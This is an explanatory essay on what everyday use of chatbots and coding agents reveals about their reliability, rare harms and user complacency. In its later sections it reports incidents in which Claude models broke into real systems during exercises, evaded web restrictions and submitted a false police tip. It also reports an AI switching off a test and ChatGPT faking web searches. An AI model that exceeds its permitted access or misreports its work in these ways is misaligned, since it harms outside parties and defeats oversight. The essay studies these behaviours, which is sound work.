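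After the second week, participants thought chatbots were less often correct. Their average rating fell from 4.07 to 3.87 out of 5, about half a standard deviation. Overall trust in chatbots hardly changed (3.27 to 3.20), and participants did not become significantly more concerned about any of the risks in the survey. They also did not report checking important information more while the warnings were on.

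Ratings of correctness and trust may have differed partly because of how participants understood the trust question. In a follow-up survey, 26 participants said they had considered both the chatbot and the warning tool when answering it. Someone might think less of the chatbot's accuracy but feel safer using it alongside the warning tool. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Of the 32 people whose trust rating had not changed, 19 described themselves as more cautious or critical than before.

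It is also unclear whether the lower opinion of chatbots was more accurate. The researchers didn't measure how many of the chatbots' answers were right, and a warning could mean only that the subject was risky, not that the answer was wrong. The tool flagged 69% of answers in conversations about physical health, nearly always because someone was relying on the chatbot for a decision about health or the law. The study also had no comparison group, and the first survey covered chatbots over the previous month, while the second covered the week with warnings.

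### How good judgement goes out of date

Even a user with perfect feedback needs time to learn how accurate a system is. Suppose a lawyer thoroughly checks two of her chatbot's answers each week, and after 20 weeks has found 36 of the 40 correct. The chatbot's true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from about 77% to 96%. If the company replaced the model halfway through, she has only about 20 results for each model.

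Skills that worked well on old models can also fail on new ones. While Russell and colleagues were testing their readers, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. Four of the five experienced readers could still recognise articles by its most powerful version. The fifth had caught 87% to 100% of AI articles in the earlier rounds but now caught only 17%, because they relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. When the researchers had the model disguise its style as well, this reader caught none. Another reader, who relied heavily on particular words, did worse when the articles came from Claude instead of ChatGPT.

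The five readers' average confidence fell from 4.48 to 4.21 when they faced the new model, so as a group they noticed a change. A lawyer whose chatbot has changed may get less warning, because the answers can look the same as before.

A model that is better overall can still be worse at some tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models interpret images, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better overall than Qwen 3.8 Max but worse at perceiving colour. No model scored above 27.5% on counting. Someone who switched from Qwen to Astra and assumed that all of the model's abilities had improved would be wrong about colour.

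Experience with people encourages this mistake. A person who can solve competition-level programming problems can almost certainly count the coffee mugs in a photograph, so people may assume the same of an AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people but that advanced models had answered incorrectly. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

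The same models were less dependable when Kelly and colleagues tested them for consistency. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and a model succeeded only if it was right across repeated attempts and variants. The five best models averaged 86% by that standard. Random errors alone can cause a drop like this. A system that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time.

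A single success is therefore poor evidence that an AI is reliable. An accountant might try a chatbot on one receipt, see it read the total correctly and then give it the other 300. Her test showed that it can read a receipt, but not how often it makes mistakes. At 97% accuracy, she should expect about nine wrong totals. Images also need particular care, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the tests by Kelly and colleagues, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

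### When experience is informative

Experience is most informative when people can observe what they are trying to judge. The developers in METR's first trial had many hours of practice and got fast, clear feedback on whether their code ran, but they couldn't tell from either whether AI was saving time. The experienced readers of AI writing had seen years of examples whose origin they knew, which was what they needed to learn to recognise it. Hours of use are therefore a poor guide to how well someone judges AI, unless we also know what the person could observe during them.

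People can create some of the missing feedback themselves. A developer who wants to know whether AI saves her time could toss a coin before each suitable task and use AI only on heads, as METR's researchers did on a larger scale. The lawyer could keep 50 questions from old cases whose answers she has already verified, and test her chatbot on them whenever the company changes the model. She would learn in an afternoon roughly what would otherwise take six months, although only about questions like those 50. Neither method would work for the tenant with the untested lease. He or she can compare the chatbot's answer with a solicitor's but can't speed up the court.

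## What everyday use can show about rare or large dangers

A lawyer who tests her chatbot on 50 old cases can learn roughly how often it makes common mistakes, but almost nothing about a failure that occurs once in a million conversations or about whether AI will cause mass unemployment. Yet in the British experiment, half an hour of office work with ChatGPT made people less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity. Using AI without trouble does justify some reassurance, and we can estimate how much with simple arithmetic.

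### What a clean record proves

Surgeons who have had no serious complications in a run of operations may conclude that the procedure is safe. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues warned against this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) and recommended a rule from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The rule works equally well for someone who has used a chatbot many times without seeing a particular failure.

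Let p be the probability that a single use fails. The probability that it goes well is 1 − p, and the probability that n independent uses all go well is (1 − p)^n. The rule finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the upper 95% limit.

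| Uses without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Someone who asks a chatbot three questions a day needs about eleven months to reach a thousand questions. If they have seen no failures by then, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, people would see an average of three failures in a thousand questions, but about one person in 20 would see none.

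The true rate may be far below the limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining a clean record with whatever else is known. For example, a man who has read that chatbots get 5% of tax questions wrong might ask 20 and find every answer correct. If the published figure is right, he still had a 36% chance of seeing no errors, so he has little reason to doubt it.

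The rule assumes independent uses and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. AI often breaks both assumptions. A thousand requests might be 50 kinds of request, each made 20 times. If the chatbot always gets a given kind right or always gets it wrong, the user has run only 50 independent trials, and the limit is about 6% rather than 0.3%.

The failure rate also depends heavily on the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Seeing the model write a thousand good emails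 would not give a user an upper limit on that rate.

Even on the same tasks, the failure rate can change without the user knowing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one version was in service than between that version and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may partly explain this variation. If the failure rate rose after the first 900 of a user's thousand uses, only the last 100 are evidence of the new rate, and the limit is back up to 3%.

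A clean record also means little if the user would have missed the failures. If someone notices only one failure in ten, a system that seems to work a thousand times in a row could still have a true failure rate of 3%.

### One in a million

The arithmetic is even less reassuring for rare harms. The table shows how often a harm that occurs once in a million conversations would appear if each person had a thousand.

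| Who is counted | Conversations | Chance of at least one case | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| A firm of 100 people | 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| A town of 10,000 people | 10 million | Almost certain | 10 |
| A million people | 1 billion | Almost certain | 1,000 |

In the last row, about 999,000 people could truthfully tell a pollster that they had never experienced such a harm. Whether the other thousand cases matter depends on the type of harm, since spoiled dinners hardly would but usable instructions for making a poison gas would.

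One person's experience barely helps distinguish a rare harm from a very rare one. A user might think a harm is equally likely to occur once in ten thousand conversations or once in a million. After a thousand conversations without the harm, she should lower her probability for the higher rate only from 50% to about 48%, because she would probably not have seen the harm at either rate. The same thousand conversations would practically rule out a rate of one in a hundred.

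AI companies see far more conversations than any user, but they can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

Researchers can learn more about rare failures by estimating their probability than by counting them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each of many questions, even when its usual answer was harmless. They then used the riskiest questions to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of misuse in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

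Another method breaks a small probability into larger ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, and search for worse behaviour among similar prompts. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the last group represents one prompt in a thousand. They use this method to study models that produce far too much text. Because the prompts are artificial, the results don't show how often customers would meet the problem. Ordinary users can't use either method, since they see one answer to a question and move on.

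### Which dangers a user can see

How common a danger is matters less if users couldn't observe it anyway.

| Danger | What a user may see | What use leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Mistakes that she checks for or that cause trouble | Mistakes that nobody checks |
| Loss of privacy | What she has typed | Who keeps it, and who obtains it later |
| Dependence | Distress or lost time when she tries to stop | Slow changes that come to feel normal |
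| Job loss | Which of her own tasks AI can do | How many people employers will need |
| Misuse by others | A scam message that she recognises | What other people ask their chatbots to do |
| Loss of human control | How well AI follows her instructions | How more capable systems act with more power |

In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied posts from two Reddit forums, one about AI's dangers and the other about chatbot addiction. Their breakdown by theme, made with language models, covers 1,185 posts. Addiction and dependence made up 15%, and fears about AI's goals, its independence or human extinction made up 12%. Economic and social disruption made up 9%, misinformation and deepfakes 4%, and privacy 2%.

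These shares depend largely on which forums were chosen, so they don't show how worried users are in general. People who use chatbots without distress have little reason to post on either forum. The posts are more useful for seeing where each fear came from. People who wrote about dependence often described their own use, including one who had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. A person who was "genuinely terrified" of superhuman AI had been following what experts said about it. Another cited a well-known incident in which GPT-4 persuaded a human to solve a CAPTCHA.

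Zhu and colleagues conclude that people often experience harm from AI by anticipating and discussing it, as well as by observing failures. Good experiences with a chatbot should therefore affect some fears much more than others. If a man worried that he would become addicted, six months of moderate use is fair evidence against that fear, though weaker if he has never tried to stop. It gives him no information about whether a fraudster is using the same product to imitate his daughter's voice.

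The 3/n rule can't be applied to loss of human control, because the rule needs a series of trials in which the danger could have occurred. If the danger comes from future systems that can do much more than today's, conversations with today's chatbots are not trials of it, however many there are. The rule doesn't work for mass unemployment either, because that depends on what employers decide over many years rather than on whether a particular conversation goes well.

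### Incidents that users could not have seen

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web access. In most cases a model that couldn't complete its task worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

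Anthropic found these actions in its own tests and internal work, so a customer who used Claude every day that summer could not have seen them. Even the organisations affected could miss them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July a model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

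Anthropic says the October cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier. In the earlier incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises that had mistakenly been connected to the internet. Fortune reported in July that none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic notified them.

The earlier incidents also show that an average failure rate can be misleading, because behaviour that is extremely rare overall can be common in a particular situation. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, mostly from tests and training, it found only four incidents of this severity. But when it recreated one of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic's checks before release had not included that situation and did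 not reveal the behaviour.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so people who use Claude to plan holidays have good reason not to worry about it when they do so. But they can't tell from that experience what the same model will do when somebody gives it a different job and fewer restrictions.

### How people learn from rare events

People don't naturally reason about clean records in this way. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues distinguish between learning about a risk from a description, such as a medicine leaflet, and learning about it from experience, as most people do when they decide whether to back up a computer. People who rely on experience tend to behave as if rare events were less likely than they are.

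Psychologists usually study this with simple gambles. In one, people repeatedly choose between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which has the same average loss. People who know the odds tend to choose the certain loss at first, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they tend to prefer the gamble. In five rounds, 77% of people would never see the large loss.

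A simple explanation for this is that people who draw small samples often never see the rare event. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen. Publishing AI's failure rates would largely solve the problem if small samples were the only cause, but if people also discount what they have seen, some would still behave as they did before.

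In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig reviewed more than a decade of research that had repeatedly found a difference between description and experience. The difference also seems to affect how much people will pay for protection. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people offered less for insurance against an unlikely loss when nobody told them its probability.

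A recent disaster can make people overestimate a rare danger. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives the example of Americans who drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to more deaths because driving is more dangerous. The reaction may also be delayed. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that in laboratory gambles, people become less sensitive to a rare event for a few rounds after it happens, and most sensitive 12 to 15 rounds later. A user whose chatbot once gave dangerous medical advice may likewise come to fear the chatbot more than its failure rate warrants.

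Liking a technology can also make people fear it less. Finucane and colleagues (2000) found that people who read about a technology's benefits often then rated its risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. They called this the affect heuristic, meaning that people judge how dangerous something is by their general feeling about it. It may explain the British result, since improving an email with ChatGPT is good evidence that ChatGPT is useful but almost none about threats to humanity. It doesn't explain everything, because in the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, one conversation with a chatbot left fear of AI's more speculative uses unchanged.

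People can even find reassurance in evidence of danger. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, in which something goes wrong but luck prevents the harm. People who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't, apparently because they counted the near misses as successes. For example, an accountant might file a return that relies on a tax rule a chatbot invented, and face no penalty because nobody audits it. She has learned that the chatbot invents rules, but she may remember only that the return went through. The false tip in Philadelphia could likewise be seen as a success, because it did no harm, or as a warning, because a model sent false information to a police website.

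### What use does teach

Everyday use can teach people some of what they need to judge larger dangers, because it shows them what AI can do and how it goes wrong. Anthropic found that the break-ins involved recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the model continue, both of which it had already seen in milder forms. Someone who asks an AI to fix a program and finds that it has switched off the test instead has seen a small version of a serious problem.

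Some misbehaviour is also common enough for users to encounter. Williams and colleagues found that one version of ChatGPT sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This happened in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, so a person who received a thousand replies had roughly a 30% chance of getting at least one such reply. But to notice it, they would have had to check what the browser was doing, and most people probably looked only at the answer.

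Learning from use can raise concern as well as lower it. The employees in North Carolina became more worried about jobs while using Copilot. Someone who sees a chatbot translate a contract in a minute also has some evidence about misuse, because the chatbot can translate scam emails just as quickly.

A thousand users who report failures to a public register together provide far better evidence than any of them has alone, provided that they notice the failures and that the register also records how often people use the system. Without a record of use, a hundred reports could mean that the system is dangerous or only that many people use it.

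### Whether a fear is correct and whether use is evidence against it

AI experts disagree about the largest dangers, so nobody can yet say whether a user's fear of losing control of AI is correct. But we can still judge whether her experience gave her a reason to change her mind by asking how much more likely that experience would have been if the danger were small than if it were large.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that people will lose control of AI, and lowers it to 5% after a pleasant year with a chatbot. That change would be justified only if such a year were nearly five times as likely in a world where AI stays under control as in one where it doesn't. But a company would want its chatbot to be helpful and polite in both worlds, and both would probably look much the same to its customers until a late stage, so her estimate should hardly have changed.

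Her new estimate of 5% may still be closer to the truth than her earlier 20%. But safety test results, incident reports and experts' arguments could give her better reasons to revise her estimate in either direction, and she could read all of them without using a chatbot.

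## Whether people check AI less as they get used to it

People whose chatbot has been right hundreds of times will probably check it less. Often they should, because verifying everything could take as long as doing the work themselves. A study showing that people check less over time therefore doesn't necessarily show complacency, which means checking too little.

### When a check is worth the time

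Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, L the cost of an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of a check. If a check catches every error, skipping it costs p × L on average, so the check is worth doing when

p × L > c

Dividing both sides by L gives a break-even error rate of c/L. Suppose an accountant needs two minutes to check a figure and loses an hour later for each error she misses. Her break-even rate is 2/60, or about 3.3%. Checking 100 figures takes her 200 minutes. If she leaves them unchecked, she loses 300 minutes when 5% are wrong and 60 minutes when 1% are wrong, so she should check them only in the first case.

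| Cost of a missed error | Break-even error rate for a two-minute check |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% |
| 1 hour | 3.3% |
| A working day (8 hours) | 0.4% |
| A working week (40 hours) | 0.08% |

She could be right to skim a chatbot's email draft but wrong to skim its contract draft. As the chatbot improves, its error rate falls below the break-even rate for more of her tasks, so she should check fewer of them.

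Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a share d of them, the condition becomes p × d × L > c. If the accountant is tired and catches half the errors in the same two minutes, her break-even rate doubles to 6.7%. Careless checking is less worthwhile, but checking more carefully may be a better response than checking less.

The rule is hard to apply because she doesn't know p. By the 3/n rule, she would need to check about 90 figures without finding an error before she could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 3.3%. Once she stops checking, she learns nothing more about p and would not notice if a new model made more mistakes. It therefore makes sense to keep checking perhaps one figure in ten, even when the errors she expects to catch don't justify the effort. She may also misjudge the costs, much as the developers in METR's study misjudged how much time AI saved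 them.

### How complacency develops

Psychologists studied complacency in pilots and control-room operators long before chatbots. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention.

In a typical experiment, participants steer a simple flight simulator and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitors the engines. They have to step in if the system misses a fault. When watching the engines is their only task, people catch nearly all the faults. When they have other work to do, they miss many more, especially if the system has been highly and consistently reliable. They watch it more closely when its reliability varies.

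People check less because their attention is limited, and they move it from a task that seems to run without them to one that needs them. Each hour without a problem makes this seem like the right choice. An office worker who answers emails while an AI prepares a report is in a similar position.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not remove it. This suggests that people may not outgrow complacency simply by gaining experience with AI, because using a system that rarely fails gives them little practice at catching its failures.

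People can miss faults without being complacent. Someone who checks one answer in ten will miss about nine errors in ten, even if that is the right amount to check. To identify complacency, researchers have to compare how much people check with how much they should.

### Drivers who got used to partial automation

That comparison is easier to make for driving. Watching the road takes little effort and a missed hazard can kill, so under the break-even rule drivers should watch almost constantly. Partial automation, which steers and controls speed, doesn't change this much, because the driver still has to take over when the system can't handle a situation.

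*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers filmed ten volunteers as they got used to driving a Volvo with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. The longer the volunteers used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. They showed no such increase with adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and distance. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the researchers later found mistakes in how they had coded the video. After they recoded it, the rise in disengagement was more than threefold, up from the twofold rise they had first reported.

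In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) added 19 drivers to the original ten. The original ten are group A in the table below, which shows the percentage of time on highways and similar roads that drivers spent on distracting activities, such as eating or using a phone.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 |
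|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, as one would expect of people who didn't yet trust it. By the second fortnight they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. Its training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups' training had emphasised its limits. But group C also had newer software and drove far more, so the training may not explain the difference.

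The changes in groups A and B are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours of the footage from the last two weeks, so the 24.7% of that time spent distracted is about nine minutes. Nearly all of group B's rise in distraction came from activities such as eating and grooming, while use of phones and the car's controls fell. In group A, the overall rise in distraction was not statistically significant, but the rise in time with both hands off the wheel, from 0.5% to 6.2%, was. Groups A and C also became more distracted when driving without automation, perhaps because they were getting used to the car or the cameras.

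A related experiment shows how people can learn to satisfy a safety check without paying more attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. Its Autopilot system reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and gave stronger warnings if they did not respond. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while that of stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time to avoid the stronger warnings, but around the reminders they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before.

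Other research on driving is more reassuring. In AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), drivers also reported doing more things unrelated to driving as they gained experience with automation, but they were less likely to use it where driving was riskier, as the break-even rule recommends. An experiment in the same research found signs that drivers may even pay more attention to their surroundings with partial automation than without it.

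The Volvo results may also be out of date. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* notes that the four-week trials used systems from 2017 and that newer ones monitor drivers differently. Drivers whose cars track their eyes might behave more carefully than drivers who only have to touch the wheel.

### Office workers who are confident in AI

Many employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they relied on AI output without evaluating it. This could have been complacent or sensible, depending on what they were using it for. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of specific tasks they had used it for. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically, which could mean checking a source, testing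 code, or revising their request until the answer met their needs.

Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the examples (59%). They were less likely to do so when they were confident that AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident in themselves.

| Increase of one point out of five in | Change in the odds of critical thinking |
|---|---|
| Confidence in AI for the task | About 50% lower |
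| Confidence in doing the task without AI | About 30% higher |
| Confidence in evaluating AI's output | About 36% higher |

Halving the odds would lower the chance of critical thinking from the average of 59% to about 42%. General trust in generative AI had no significant link with critical thinking. People seem to decide how much to think based on what they expect of AI on the specific task, so a survey of only their general trust in AI may be a poor measure of how carefully they use it. The AAA Foundation likewise found that drivers' trust in automation did not appear to influence their attention.

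Many of the reasons people gave for not thinking critically fit the break-even rule. Fifty-five participants mentioned trivial tasks, where a missed error does little harm. Another 58 said the answers were hard to inspect, often because they didn't know the subject, which makes checking slower and less likely to find errors. The most common reason was trust in AI and reliance on it (83 participants). One of them explained that on simple factual questions "ChatGPT usually gives good answers". If that is true, checking less is reasonable. But a few participants believed that AI's answers were always truthful, which no version of the rule would justify.

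An error may also harm someone other than the person who failed to check. Forty-four participants gave lack of time as a reason, including a sales representative who said they "must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job". Checking would make that quota harder to meet, while the harm from a mistake may fall on a customer. An employee can then have good reason to check less than would be best for everyone affected. An employer who wants more checking would do better to allow time for it than to warn staff about complacency.

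The results don't show that getting used to AI makes people think less. Lee and colleagues questioned everyone once and did not compare new users with experienced ones. Low confidence in an AI could also be a result of checking its work and finding mistakes, rather than the reason people check. Participants also judged their own thinking, and someone who has grown used to not checking may not remember that there was anything to check.

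### Programmers who stopped approving every step

Records of what people do don't depend on their memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such records to compare people who had used Claude Code for different numbers of sessions. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. During the study period, in late 2025 and early 2026, it asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

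| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent could act without any approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but interrupted it more often.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent. New users approve each command and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is quite plausible for software, because testing the finished program may reveal more than approving fifty commands one at a time. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. Under the break-even rule, people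 should check less when errors become rarer.

The same figures are also consistent with growing carelessness. The share of sessions in which users had switched off approval prompts was at least 20 percentage points higher for experienced users than for new ones, but experienced users interrupted only about four more turns in every hundred. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that they "don't intervene much more often". A new user can object to a command by refusing permission, but someone who has switched off the prompts can't, so the total number of objections may have fallen even though interruptions rose.

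Users also interrupt for reasons other than vigilance. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also set the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. If their turns lasted twice as long, they would interrupt about twice as many turns without being any more watchful. That is close to the increase Anthropic found.

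Selection could also explain part of the pattern. The comparison covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its results in February had averaged about five a day. Programmers who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Some users who approved everything automatically may have intended to from the start and needed only a few sessions to find the setting.

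Both interpretations could be true of the same programmer. With experience, she may get quicker at noticing when the agent is wasting time, which is obvious on the screen, but still miss a change that lets strangers read her customers' records.

### Planted errors

Researchers could test the two interpretations by planting errors in the agent's work and counting how many errors users catch at each level of experience. If experienced users have become skilled supervisors, they should catch at least as many serious errors as beginners while inspecting fewer actions, whereas if they have become careless, they should catch fewer. The errors would have to vary in severity, because letting a spelling mistake through may be a reasonable way to save time, but letting through a command that deletes a database is not. Asking people how careful they are would be a poor substitute, since people can come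 to rely on a tool without noticing.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

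Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the flight simulator results, where a long run of uneventful monitoring led people to miss an important fault. Refusing a clearly dangerous command takes almost no effort, so most of these approvals are hard to justify as a sensible way to save effort.

But the decline happened within single sessions. It may reflect temporary tiredness or boredom, and it doesn't show whether someone in their 750th session catches less than someone in their tenth. The testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by working faster. None of the testers was working on their own project, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most permission prompts with an automated check,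 which gave it a reason to emphasise how badly people did.

To measure the effect of experience, a company could plant the same harmless prompt in some users' tenth session, others' hundredth and others' five-hundredth. It would need about 700 people at each level to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 15% catch rate from a 10% one. It would also have to randomly assign new users to one of the three sessions when they signed up, and keep track of those who left. Otherwise the most experienced group would again consist of people who had liked the agent enough to stay.

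The low catch rate also affects whether permission prompts are worth reading. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds to read and a missed dangerous command wastes 50 hours of work. If readers caught every dangerous command, reading the prompts would save time overall if more than one command in 18,000 was dangerous. If they caught 13.6%, the testers' average, more than about one in 2,450 would have to be dangerous, and if they caught 5%, more than one in 900. Showing people more prompts could therefore make each one less useful, if the extra prompts wear down their attention.

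Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which could be right if nearly all the commands are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than errors caught. Still, these users are evidently willing to disagree when the agent asks them less often and about something they can judge.
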